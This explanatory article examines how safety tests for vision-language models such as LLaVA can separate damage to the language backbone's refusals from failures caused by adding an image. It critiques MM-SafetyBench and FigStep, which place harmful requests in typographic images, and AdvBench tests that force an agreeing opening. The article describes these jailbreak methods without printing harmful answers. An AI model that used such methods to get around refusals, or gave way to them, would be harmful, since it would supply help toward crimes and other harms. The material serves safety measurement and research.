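# Separating backbone safety erosion from visual jailbreaks in multimodal safety tests

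## How a vision-language model is built and two ways its safety can fail

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about charts. Developers usually make one by further training a text-only language model on images paired with text. Before this training, the language model has normally learned to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime.

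A vision-language model often refuses fewer harmful requests than the language model it was built from. Two faults can cause this. The further training may have damaged the refusals, so that the model answers harmful text-only requests that the original language model refused. Or the refusals may still work on text but fail when the request includes an image. Many safety tests report a single percentage of harmful answers, which can be the same for either fault.

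### Encoder, connector and backbone

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which shows the usual construction of a vision-language model in its simplest form. Much of the safety research on this question uses LLaVA or its successor.

A language model does not work on words directly. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and swaps each token for a list of numbers, its embedding. Everything after that is arithmetic on those lists. To bring a picture into the same arithmetic, LLaVA first passes it through an image encoder, a separate network called CLIP, which returns a list of numbers for each small patch of the image. These lists have the wrong length for the language model, and it has never learned to read them. The connector translates them. In LLaVA the connector is a single matrix W, and the translation is one multiplication:

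H = W · Z

Here Z is the encoder's output and H is a sequence of "visual tokens", each with the same dimension as a word embedding. The language model, called the backbone, then processes the visual and word tokens as one sequence and generates an answer. LLaVA's backbone was Vicuna, an open chat model.

The next version, LLaVA-1.5, replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). This connector takes in 1,024 numbers per patch and outputs 4,096, according to *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which still uses LLaVA-1.5 as a test bed. With these sizes, the connector has about 21 million weights, compared with 7 billion in the smaller of the two backbones. Newer models use the same basic design. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL also consists of an image encoder, a two-layer connector (called a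 merger) and a language model, though it feeds some visual information into the backbone's first three layers as well (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

### How the backbone learns to refuse

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained refusals into its language models of the same name. Annotators first wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, along with safe answers for the model to imitate. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators picked the safest of several answers to a risky prompt, a second model learned to predict their choices, and Meta trained the chat model to give answers that the second model scored highly. Meta also used context distillation, which involved adding a reminder to be safe and responsible before risky prompts, collecting the more careful answers that resulted, and training the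 model to give them without the reminder.

Meta also increased the number of safety examples from none to about 100,000 while keeping about 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour constant, and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared.

Every prompt in this procedure was text. The resulting refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other abilities. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three language models to refuse using imitation, imitation with written-out reasoning, and preference comparisons, and found that the method changed how the model computes a refusal. None of the methods produced refusals that were at once spread beyond a few fragile components, harmless to general ability and still easy to correct.

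*"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) reports that Vicuna's makers tuned it on conversations with closed models such as GPT-4. Vicuna presumably learned to refuse indirectly, by imitating those conversations. Version 1.5 started from Llama 2.

### What visual tuning changes

Visual tuning is the further training that turns the backbone into a vision-language model. LLaVA's visual tuning has two stages. In both, the model receives an image and an instruction and learns to make a reference answer more probable. The stages differ in which weights they update.

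The first stage trains only the connector, using 595,000 captioned images. The second trains the connector and the whole backbone, using 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. The image encoder stays fixed throughout.

Text-only requests don't use the connector, so after stage one they run through exactly the same weights as before visual tuning, and the model's refusals of them cannot have got worse. Stage two changes those weights, so refusals can get worse. GPT-4 wrote the stage-two examples from captions and object positions. They are conversations about a picture, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions, and nothing in the recipe trains the model to refuse.

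The training need not be long. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 examples in the first stage and 665,000 in the second, and the second took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors. Some early vision-language models kept the backbone frozen for good, to preserve its language skills. Developers moved away from this because such models did worse on images, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*

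Qwen3-VL follows the same order on a far larger scale. Its developers trained the connector alone on 67 billion tokens, then all the weights on about 2.1 trillion, mixing in text-only data to protect the backbone's language ability. They then post-trained the model in a separate round, using imitation, learning from stronger models, and reinforcement learning. Comparing Qwen3-VL with a text-only Qwen3 therefore captures much more than the effect of adding image input, which makes it a less clean test than the same comparison for LLaVA.

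### Backbone erosion and the image effect

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) write that vision-language models are vulnerable to attack through both text-only inputs and inputs with an image. Text-only inputs are a risk because visual tuning breaks the backbone's safety training, and images add risks of their own.

Backbone erosion occurs when changes to the model's weights stop it from refusing harmful requests written in ordinary words, even when no image is present. The image effect is the rise in harmful answers when someone adds or changes an image and leaves the rest of the request the same. This can happen even if the weights are undamaged. The backbone learned to refuse from word tokens only, so it is not guaranteed to refuse when the harmful meaning comes through visual tokens.

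A model can have both failures, and fixing one may not fix the other. When Lee and colleagues added safety examples with pictures to visual tuning, harmful answers on image tests fell close to zero, but most of the harmful answers to text-only requests remained.

### Attack success rate and the judge

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered. Higher is less safe. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the pieces formally. A system L receives a prompt P under a configuration φ, which covers the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's words), the temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each token), the limit on answer length and similar settings. It returns a response L(P; φ). A judge J looks at the response and the prompt and gives 1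 for a successful attack or 0 for a failed one. With one response to each of n requests,

attack success rate = (1/n) · Σ J(L(Pᵢ; φ); Pᵢ)

The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model. Zong and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success and checked the results with Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text. In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) read 1,800 answers themselves and sorted them into refusals, neutral answers, harmful answers and unusable ones.

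*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that "success" can mean different things: a broken policy, a missing refusal, useful help towards a harmful goal or a completed task. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of harmful requests, is fairly strict. It counts an answer that carries out the harmful behaviour, even with a warning attached, but not one that merely discusses it. Judges also make mistakes, and their error rates vary between models.

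### Three cells and two differences

Separating erosion from the image effect takes three measurements.

| | Request in text only | Request with an image |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone, before visual tuning | B | no measurement possible |
| Vision-language model, after visual tuning | T | V |

B is the backbone baseline. T is the score of the tuned model on the same words with no image, and V is its score once the image is there. Then:

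erosion = T − B

image effect = V − T

total rise = V − B = erosion + image effect

The fourth cell stays empty because the backbone has no way to take in an image.

In an invented example, the backbone answers 5% of harmful requests. The tuned model answers 20% of them when they are given as text alone and 60% when an image is added. Erosion accounts for 15 percentage points of the 55-point rise, and the image accounts for the other 40.

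Now suppose a benchmark publishes only the 60%. All four of these invented models fit:

| Model | B | T | V | Erosion | Image effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 60% | 15 points | 40 points |
| 2 | 5% | 58% | 60% | 53 points | 2 points |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 60% | 0 points | 55 points |
| 4 | 55% | 57% | 60% | 2 points | 3 points |

Model 2 lost its refusals in training, and adding an image makes little difference. Model 3 kept all its refusals and fails only when given an image. Model 4's backbone was already unsafe before training. The third cell alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from training, how much came from the image, or how large the rise was.

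Either difference can also be negative. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent models 100 harmful requests with and without a blank image, keeping the text byte-identical. Adding the image raised the rate of harmful answers from 48% to 81% for the open model Pixtral-12B, but lowered it from 18% to zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Pixtral increase is a net figure, since 37 answers became harmful and 4 stopped being harmful.

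### When the sum holds

The addition works because T appears in both differences and cancels. If one experiment measures erosion with T and another measures the image effect with a different text score T′, the two parts add up to the total rise plus T − T′, and this extra term does not measure safety. So the requests, their wording, the prompt template, the decoding settings and the judge have to be the same in all three cells.

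Some studies break this rule. Lee and colleagues drew their text-only requests from two benchmarks and their image requests from three others. This suits their purpose, but the difference between the two scores would reflect both the images and the change of questions. HADES, an attack that embeds harmful content in an image, raised harmful answers by 20 to 40 points, but it also changed the written request, so *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) concludes that the image's effect cannot be separated from the wording's. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) makes a tighter comparison by moving the full instruction from the text into a picture without changing its meaning. Harmful answers rose by an average of 11.6 points over the text-only version.

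The template, the fixed text that surrounds the request, can change how often a model refuses, even without an image. When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a system message that only told it to respond to the text of the request, its refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions rose from 14% to 24%. They collected every comparison in a single run because the models they tested sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0.

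Decoding includes the number of tries. If a request succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a comparison in which one attack got 392 tries per request and the other got one. Even at p = 1%, 392 tries produce at least one success 98% of the time. It is easy to make the same mistake in an image test. Suppose a tuned model answers each harmful request one time in five, and a tester asks once in text but then tries five different pictures and counts any success. The score rises from 20% to about 67% even if the pictures have no effect.

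### Designs with a cell missing

Pantazopoulos and colleagues compared three vision-language models with their backbones on 40 harmful questions, with and without added jailbreak text (wording designed to get past refusals). LLaVA-1.5 gave more harmful answers than its backbone, Vicuna, by 6 points on the plain questions and 27.5 points with the jailbreak text, and they attributed this to forgetting during visual tuning. But the tuned models always received an image, either a relevant photograph or a blank white one, so the comparison lacks the middle cell, the tuned model tested without an image. The difference they measured is V − B, the total rise, which doesn't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the image.

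Pantazopoulos and colleagues meant the blank image to stand in for text-only use, but it does this poorly, at least for this family of models. When Zhang and colleagues added a blank image to otherwise identical requests, harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 rose by 39 points. Forgetting may well have happened in Pantazopoulos and colleagues' models, but their design doesn't show how much of the rise they measured was due to it.

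For some newer models, the first cell, B, cannot be measured. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards early fusion, in which developers train on images and text together from the beginning, and gives Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemini as examples. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) defines the pure case as multimodal training from the first step. A model trained that way never had a text-only backbone, so there is no B to subtract. T and V can still be measured, so the image effect can still be calculated.

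## MM-SafetyBench and FigStep: harmful requests shown as images

MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, published by separate research groups in late 2023, are safety tests that move the harmful words from the written request into an image. Researchers still use both. Both papers also report how often models answer the same harmful questions in plain text, so the models they cover have a score with an image (V) and a score without one (T). Neither group tested a backbone by itself, so the backbone score (B) is missing.

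### How MM-SafetyBench works

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *MM-SafetyBench* from 13 scenarios that the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 write questions for each. They removed near-duplicates and questions that GPT-4 was willing to answer precisely. This left 1,680 questions, with the number per scenario ranging from 44 for malware to 167 for financial advice.

GPT-4 then picked out each question's key phrase, the few words that name the product or activity the question is about. Liu and colleagues made three images from every phrase:

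- a picture from the image generator Stable Diffusion
- a typographic image with the phrase in black on white
- a combined image, with the generated picture on top and the typed phrase below it

Three images for each of 1,680 questions make 5,040 image-text pairs.

Finally, GPT-4 reworded the questions to replace the key phrase with a reference to the image, so a model needs the image to determine what the request is about. The text-only baseline uses the original question, which includes the key phrase, without an image.

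GPT-4 also judges the answers, using rules that depend on the scenario. In eight scenarios, an attack succeeds if the answer contains harmful content. In the two political scenarios, it succeeds unless the model declines to take part. In law, finance and health, it succeeds unless the model says it isn't qualified to advise. For example, one of the paper's health questions asks for advice on managing menopause symptoms, and a sensible answer without that disclaimer counts as a successful attack.

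### One average for two kinds of question

Liu and colleagues report that, on average across the 13 scenarios, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 41.0% of requests in text alone, 45.4% with generated images, 71.5% with typographic images and 72.1% with combined images. The table below groups the scenarios by the kind of rule the judge applied. The two group means are calculated from the published rows.

| Scenario | Questions | Text only | Generated image | Typographic image | Combined image |
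|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 97 | 5.3% | 22.7% | 79.4% | 77.3% |
| Hate speech | 163 | 3.8% | 16.6% | 39.9% | 47.9% |
| Malware | 44 | 26.3% | 20.5% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| Physical harm | 144 | 13.2% | 20.1% | 60.4% | 62.5% |
| Economic harm | 122 | 3.0% | 4.1% | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| Fraud | 154 | 9.2% | 20.1% | 72.7% | 66.9% |
| Pornography | 109 | 18.9% | 11.9% | 53.2% | 53.2% |
| Privacy violations | 139 | 11.3% | 12.9% | 55.4% | 51.1% |
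| **Mean of these eight** | 972 | **11.4%** | **16.1%** | **55.2%** | **55.6%** |
| Political lobbying | 153 | 84.3% | 73.9% | 94.8% | 96.7% |
| Legal opinion | 130 | 79.4% | 92.3% | 94.6% | 96.9% |
| Financial advice | 167 | 92.2% | 97.0% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Health consultation | 109 | 90.9% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Government decisions | 149 | 95.4% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| **Mean of these five** | 708 | **88.4%** | **92.2%** | **97.6%** | **98.6%** |
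| **Published average** | 1,680 | **41.0%** | **45.4%** | **71.5%** | **72.1%** |

LLaVA-1.5-7B's text-only average of 41.0% combines two very different groups of scenarios. In the eight plainly harmful ones, the model answered about one text-only request in nine, and the combined images raised that rate by 44 points. In the other five, which cover politics, law, finance, health and government, it answered nearly every text-only request, so the images could add only about 10 points. These five scenarios contribute 34.0 of the 41.0 points in the average. Someone who saw only the average might well conclude that the model had lost much of its ability to refuse before any image appeared.

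The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B shows the same split. Its score rises from 15.6% to 57.0% in the eight harmful scenarios and from 90.8% to 98.4% in the other five. The average is even more misleading for MiniGPT-4, another early vision-language model. It rises by only 10 points, from 36.1% to 46.1%, although in the harmful scenarios MiniGPT-4 went from almost never answering (0.7%) to answering 17.9% of requests. In the other five, its score fell slightly, from 92.8% to 91.2%.

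Some later papers deal with this by dropping the five scenarios. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024), which proposes a defence against image attacks, tests only the other eight, on the grounds that even text-only language models do badly on the rest. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) builds a new benchmark of 400 image-question pairs on the same eight. Others keep the original mix. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026) draws about 12% of the questions from each scenario, so roughly 42% of its sample comes from the five where a model can fail by leaving out a disclaimer.

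### What the text-only column leaves open

The 44-point rise in the harmful scenarios can't be attributed to the image alone, because the wording changes too. The text-only model gets a direct question containing the harmful phrase, while the model with an image gets a longer, vaguer text that never names the harm. A model could answer the second prompt more often because the phrase has moved into a picture, or because indirect requests trigger fewer refusals in any form. Liu and colleagues would have had to test the indirect wording with the key phrase supplied in text to tell these explanations apart.

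Rewording can also lower the score. The text paired with the generated images refers to a phrase in the image, but each image contains only a scene that Stable Diffusion generated from that phrase, so the model has to infer the subject. This may partly explain why generated images have so much less effect than typographic ones, and why they lowered the score for malware and pornography.

LLaVA-1.5-7B's text-only baseline score for malware is 26.32%, which would be 11.6 of the 44 questions. Its other text-only scores don't match whole numbers of questions either, though all of its image scores and MiniGPT-4's text-only scores do. LLaVA's text-only scores may therefore come from a slightly different set of questions, or from an average over several runs. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch. The discrepancy is unlikely to matter for a 44-point gap, but it would matter for a gap of 4 points,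 which is about what the generated images added.

A separate problem is that the table has no row for Vicuna, the backbone of LLaVA-1.5. Liu and colleagues noticed the high text-only scores in the political and professional scenarios and suggested that Vicuna may not be well aligned on these topics, but they were guessing B from T. The scores could also come from visual tuning, which can't be ruled out without Vicuna's own results.

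The table does put an upper bound on erosion, though. Since B can't be below zero, erosion (T − B) can't be larger than T. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, that bound is 11.4 points in the eight harmful scenarios, compared with the 44.2 points added by the image and the new wording. In the other five scenarios, the bound is 88.4 points, which is too high to be informative. The bound covers only erosion that appears on plainly worded text requests. Visual tuning might have weakened refusals only for indirect requests, and this baseline would miss that.

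An appendix to the paper compares LLaVA on two backbones, Vicuna-7B and the smaller Phi-2. With combined images, the Vicuna version answered 77.3% of requests and the Phi-2 version 66.7%. Liu and colleagues link the difference to the larger model's better instruction-following. But both figures are V scores, and without text-only scores for the two models or their backbones, the 10.6-point gap could come from differences in how often the backbones originally refused, in how tuning changed those refusals, or in how well each model reads images. The comparison also used a 168-question version of the benchmark, with only five questions on malware.

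### Relevant and irrelevant images

In one experiment in the paper, Liu and colleagues kept the question the same and changed only the picture. They paired each of 300 harmful questions from three scenarios with a relevant picture and an irrelevant one. With the irrelevant picture, LLaVA-1.5 answered about 5.1% of the questions on illegal activity and 2.3% of those on hate speech. With the relevant picture, it answered far more.

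MM-SafetyBench's explanation is that a relevant image activates the model's vision-language alignment module, which developers usually train on data with no safety examples, and the model then fails to recognise the harmful question. With an irrelevant image, the language model dominates and refuses.

The result is good evidence of an image effect, since the question stays the same and only the picture changes. The explanation is much less secure. LLaVA's connector translates every image the same way, whether or not it is relevant to the question, so "activates" can't literally mean that the module switches on only for some pictures. A relevant image might instead make the exchange look more like the image questions in visual tuning, where the right response was always to answer. Liu and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

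The two sets of pictures differ in source as well as relevance. The relevant ones came from a Google image search, and the irrelevant ones came from LLaVA-150K, a collection made for training LLaVA. The irrelevant pictures may simply have been more similar to the model's training data.

The low scores with irrelevant pictures are close to the text-only scores for the same two scenarios (5.3% and 3.8%), which suggests that an unrelated image has almost no effect. This is hard to reconcile with the large rise Zhang and colleagues measured in LLaVA-1.5-7B with a blank image. The two experiments used different questions and judges, and a blank image differs from a street scene, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

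In a third experiment, Liu and colleagues put a short instruction before each request, telling LLaVA-1.5 to refuse if the request was harmful. With combined images, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 72.1% to 17.1%. It fell from 55.6% to 5.1% in the eight harmful scenarios and from 98.6% to 36.3% in the other five. The model evidently read the pictures and could tell that many of the requests were harmful once prompted to check. This fits the idea that its refusals were intact but the image requests failed to trigger them. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model with badly damaged refusals might also obey a direct instruction to refuse.

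### Models that look safe because they can't read the image

Liu and colleagues tested 12 vision-language models and found three reasons why some scored low without being safe in any useful sense. Some models misread the words in the picture, and some ignored the instruction and described the image. Others avoided inventing things so strictly that they gave no real answer. Liu and colleagues put CogVLM, which has extra trainable parts for images inside its language model, in this last group.

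To catch such cases they added a second measure, the refusal rate, which is the share of answers that begin by refusing:

refusal rate = number of answers that open with a refusal / number of requests

A capable and safe model should have a low attack success rate and a high refusal rate. If both are low, most of the answers were neither harmful nor refusals, and the model probably misunderstood the requests. None of the models did well on both measures. LLaVA-1.5 seldom refused and often gave harmful answers, while IDEFICS was safe because it produced irrelevant text.

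Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, show how large this effect can be. They translated MM-SafetyBench into 12 languages and ran it on PALO and PARROT, two LLaVA-style models whose makers had added languages during visual tuning. When the harmful phrase was drawn in English, the share of unsafe answers reached 35% for PALO and 39% for PARROT. When it was in Bengali, Hindi or Urdu, PALO's share was between zero and 4%. PALO's refusal rate on those images was also close to zero, so its unsafe share fell because it couldn't read the script, not because it was more careful, which Malik and colleagues call "safety-by-failure".

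The pattern was the same for written requests. PALO gave unsafe answers to 6% of them in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, again with few refusals. In languages the two models handled well, their rates were between 24% and 33%. Qwen3-VL, whose developers used several languages at every stage of training, showed the reverse pattern, giving unsafe answers to 3% of requests in English and 16% in Bengali.

Malik and colleagues take Qwen3-VL's results as a sign of real alignment across languages. That seems reasonable for written requests. For typographic images, its rate of unsafe answers ranged from 5% to 16% and its refusal rate from 4% to 21%, so at least 63% of its answers were neither. Some of those may have been safe and helpful, but others may have been the same kind of miss that kept PALO's score down.

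These misses can distort the split between erosion and the image effect in either direction. If a model can't read the picture, V is too low and the image effect looks small or negative. If it handles text alone badly, T is too low and the image effect looks too big. Because of them, a developer could also improve a model's reading without changing its refusals and see its MM-SafetyBench score get worse.

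### FigStep and its typed-out control

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) used simpler pictures than MM-SafetyBench's combined images. They rephrased each harmful question as a short statement and showed it as text on a white background. The accompanying text prompt is harmless by itself and asks the model to complete what the picture shows. They wrote 500 questions with GPT-4's help, 50 on each of ten topics, and people judged all the answers. An attack counted as successful if any of five tries worked.

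| Model | Backbone | Plain question in text | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-1.5-7B | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Vicuna-1.5-13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Llama-2-chat-7B | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna-7B | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna-13B | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | Vicuna-1.5-7B | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| **Average** | | **44.8%** | **82.5%** |

GPT-4V and GPT-4o, the two closed models they tried, also answered more often with FigStep than without it.

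The MiniGPT-4 rows are more informative about the backbone than anything in MM-SafetyBench's table for LLaVA. Gong and colleagues note that MiniGPT-4's training changed only the connector. Text-only requests therefore run through the unchanged language model, so T should equal B and erosion should be zero, as long as the prompt template is the same. The 58.8-point rise for the Llama 2 version must then come from the image, the new wording or the number of tries. In the Vicuna-13B version, the backbone already answered 83.4% of the questions, and FigStep added only 1.8 points.

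These rows also help with the question that Liu and colleagues left open about law, finance and health, which are among Gong and colleagues' ten topics. On these three, the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 answered 67.3% of the plain text questions, compared with 5.1% on the other seven. Its language model had extensive safety training and no visual tuning of its weights, so at least for Llama 2, the high text-only scores were there from the start. Vicuna may well be similar, but neither paper measured it.

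CogVLM's 8.2% shouldn't be used as the backbone baseline that LLaVA-1.5-7B lacks, even though the two models share a backbone and CogVLM's makers didn't retrain the original language weights. Using it would give LLaVA-1.5-7B an erosion of 49 points, but CogVLM's low score doesn't come from refusing. Gong and colleagues found that most of its answers to text-only questions were meaningless, often remarks that the image contained no such information when there was no image. The same failure inflates CogVLM's 78.8-point gap between text and FigStep.

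Like MM-SafetyBench, the main FigStep comparison changes the wording and the image together. Gong and colleagues also ran a control that separates the two. On a smaller set of 50 questions, they sent both the words in FigStep's image and its written instruction as text. In another condition, they showed the plain question as an image and asked the model to answer it.

| Model | Plain question, typed | Plain question, drawn | FigStep wording, all typed | FigStep |
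|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 32% | 0% | 60% | 92% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | 18% | 26% | 30% | 90% |
| CogVLM | 10% | 4% | 0% | 82% |

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the wording accounts for 28 points of the 60-point rise, and moving the harmful words into the picture accounts for the other 32. Comparing only the first and last columns would therefore make the image effect look almost twice as large as it is. For MiniGPT-4, the wording adds 12 points and the picture adds 60. CogVLM's zero is probably another case of a model not understanding text-only input. With 50 questions, each question is worth 2 points, so LLaVA's split could easily be off by 10 points or more.

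LLaVA answered 32% of the plain questions when they were typed and none when they were drawn as images. With FigStep's wording, putting the text in an image instead raised the score by 32 points. Gong and colleagues think that a direct question, even a drawn one, triggers refusals more easily than a request to complete something. They don't report refusal rates, so some of the unanswered questions may be misses rather than refusals. Either way, the size and even the sign of the image effect depended on the wording, so a single figure for LLaVA would be misleading.

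The number of tries is a weaker part of the design. The paper describes the five-try rule for FigStep but doesn't specify whether the plain questions also got five tries. If they got only one, FigStep's extra tries explain part of the gap in the main table, but they can't explain most of it. In a separate test on the 50 questions, a single FigStep try succeeded 82% of the time against LLaVA and about 60% against MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM, still far above each model's score on plain text.

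Gong and colleagues also compared the models' last-layer representations of harmful and harmless questions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two kinds of question formed separate clusters when presented as text but overlapped when presented as FigStep images. This would explain why refusals fail, if the models rely on that separation to decide when to refuse. However, the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of a much higher-dimensional space, and in CogVLM the clusters overlapped for text as well.

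### Later papers disagree about what MM-SafetyBench contains

Papers that use MM-SafetyBench don't all describe it the same way. *SGM* (2025) gives the original account, with 1,680 questions, three image types and 5,040 question-image pairs. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) also counts 5,040 examples with images and treats the text-only questions as an addition, as does *Eyes Closed, Safety On*.

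Malik and colleagues also reach 5,040, but they count text-only, typographic and combined versions and leave out the generated images. Their text-only requests come with a black image, so they aren't a clean measure of T. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (Fu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lists text-only prompts as a fourth type of "malicious images". *The Safety Reminder* (2025) gives the total as 1,680 text-image pairs, which would mean one image per question.

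This affects the results whenever someone reports a single score. Taking LLaVA-1.5-7B's published figures and averaging them according to the different descriptions gives:

| What goes into the score | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|
| Combined images only | 72.1% |
| All three image types | 63.0% |
| Text-only, typographic and combined | 61.6% |
| Text-only and all three image types | 57.5% |
| Combined images, eight harmful scenarios only | 55.6% |

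The model's answers are the same in every row. Malik and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting each version separately. Fu and colleagues give one overall figure per model, such as 36.3% for Qwen2.5-VL under a different judge. If that figure includes text-only prompts, it mixes T with V.

Papers also differ on whether the harmful content is in the image or the text. *SGM* places the unsafe meaning in the images. That fits the reworded questions, although Gong and colleagues' control shows that rewording can raise the score without any picture. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) lists query-relevant images, the kind MM-SafetyBench uses, among tests that pair unsafe text instructions with images. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* describes each item as a harmful question paired with an image. Both descriptions fit the original questions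 better than the reworded ones, from which GPT-4 had removed the harmful phrase. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) shows an example in which the text prompt next to the image is the full harmful request. A team that ran the benchmark this way would give the model the harmful words both as text and as a picture, which differs from the experiment that produced Liu and colleagues' scores.

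## The same text given to LLaVA and to the language model beneath it

Neither MM-SafetyBench nor FigStep has a backbone baseline, so neither can measure erosion directly. Zong and colleagues measured that baseline for LLaVA-1.5. They gave the same text, with no image, to each vision-language model and to the language model it came from, which gives T − B.

Their harmful requests came from two collections. AdvBench is a list of about 500 openly harmful instructions, which they ran once as written and once with an added line telling the model to start its answer with a phrase of agreement. XSTest has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo. They set the temperature to 0 and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as acceptance.

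| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, forced opening | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B (backbone) | 3.3% | 69.4% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.5% | 78.3% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, cleaned training data | 5.8% | 73.3% | 22.5% | 83.1% |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B (backbone) | 0.4% | 49.8% | 5.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.1% | 74.2% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, cleaned training data | 1.7% | 63.5% | 6.5% | 83.2% |
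| Llama-2-chat-7B (backbone) | 0.0% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 68.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.0% | 22.5% | 16.5% | 88.8% |

Every tuned model accepted more harmful requests than its backbone in every test. No image was present, so the image effect can't explain the increase.

On plain AdvBench requests, LLaVA gave slightly more harmful answers than its backbone, about 16 more for the 7-billion-parameter model and 9 more for the larger one. MiniGPT-v2 gave about 100, although its backbone, Llama-2-chat, gave none and was the safest of the three. Part of that gap may come from the system prompt, because Zong and colleagues used each model's default where it had one, and Llama-2-chat and MiniGPT-v2 may have had different defaults.

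Scoring the answers with a word list also affects the results. When Zong and colleagues re-scored them with Llama Guard, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rise on unsafe XSTest questions shrank from 17 points to 9.5, and its rise with the forced opening almost vanished (81.0% to 81.2%).

### Why erosion depends on how hard the requests are

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, erosion is 1.7 points on plain AdvBench requests and 24.4 points on the same requests with a forced opening. Both figures measure the effect of the same change in the weights.

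A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each request has a score for how strongly it triggers refusal, and the model answers every request that scores below a threshold c. Write F(c) for the share of requests below c. If visual tuning raises the threshold by δ, then

erosion = F(c + δ) − F(c)

This is the share of requests that lie between the old threshold and the new one. Most plain AdvBench requests are so openly harmful that they lie far above both thresholds, and the models still refuse them. The forced opening pushes many of them close to the threshold, where a small shift changes the outcome. If the backbone already answers nearly all the requests, erosion looks small again.

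The odds of an answer (answers divided by refusals) are less sensitive to this than percentage points. Doubling the odds raises a model's answer rate from 1% to 2%, from 50% to 67%, or from 95% to 97%. By this measure, the 13-billion-parameter model's safety eroded more on the plain requests, where the odds rose more than fivefold, than with the forced opening, where they rose about threefold. The fivefold figure is very imprecise because it is based on 2 answers from the backbone and 11 from LLaVA.

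An erosion figure therefore means little without the backbone's own score and a description of the requests. A test with only requests that any model would refuse could easily miss the erosion.

### A general shift towards complying

LLaVA-1.5-7B also accepted more of the safe XSTest questions, 91.2% compared with Vicuna's 74.0%. Taken alone, that is an improvement, since Vicuna wrongly refused about a quarter of them.

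Tuning did not narrow the gap between the models' acceptance rates for harmless and harmful requests, which should have shrunk if tuning had damaged their ability to tell the two apart. The gap was 64.5 points for Vicuna-7B and 64.7 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. It widened from 69.7 to 75.2 points in the 13-billion-parameter pair and from 65.4 to 72.3 in the Llama 2 pair.

The odds of acceptance suggest the same conclusion for LLaVA. In the smaller model, they rose by a factor of 3.4 for unsafe questions and 3.6 for safe ones. In the larger model, they rose by a factor of 1.9 for both. For MiniGPT-v2, they rose by a factor of 6.4 for unsafe questions and 3.7 for safe ones. This difference might indicate an extra loss specific to harmful requests, but Llama 2 accepted only 6 unsafe questions, so chance could account for it.

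At least for LLaVA, these results suggest a general shift towards complying rather than a loss specific to safety. The models seem to distinguish the two kinds of question about as well as before but have a higher threshold for refusing. This still counts as erosion, because the tuned model answers harmful requests that its backbone refused. The shift would also fit the training data, which contain few refusals, so training on them rewards answering.

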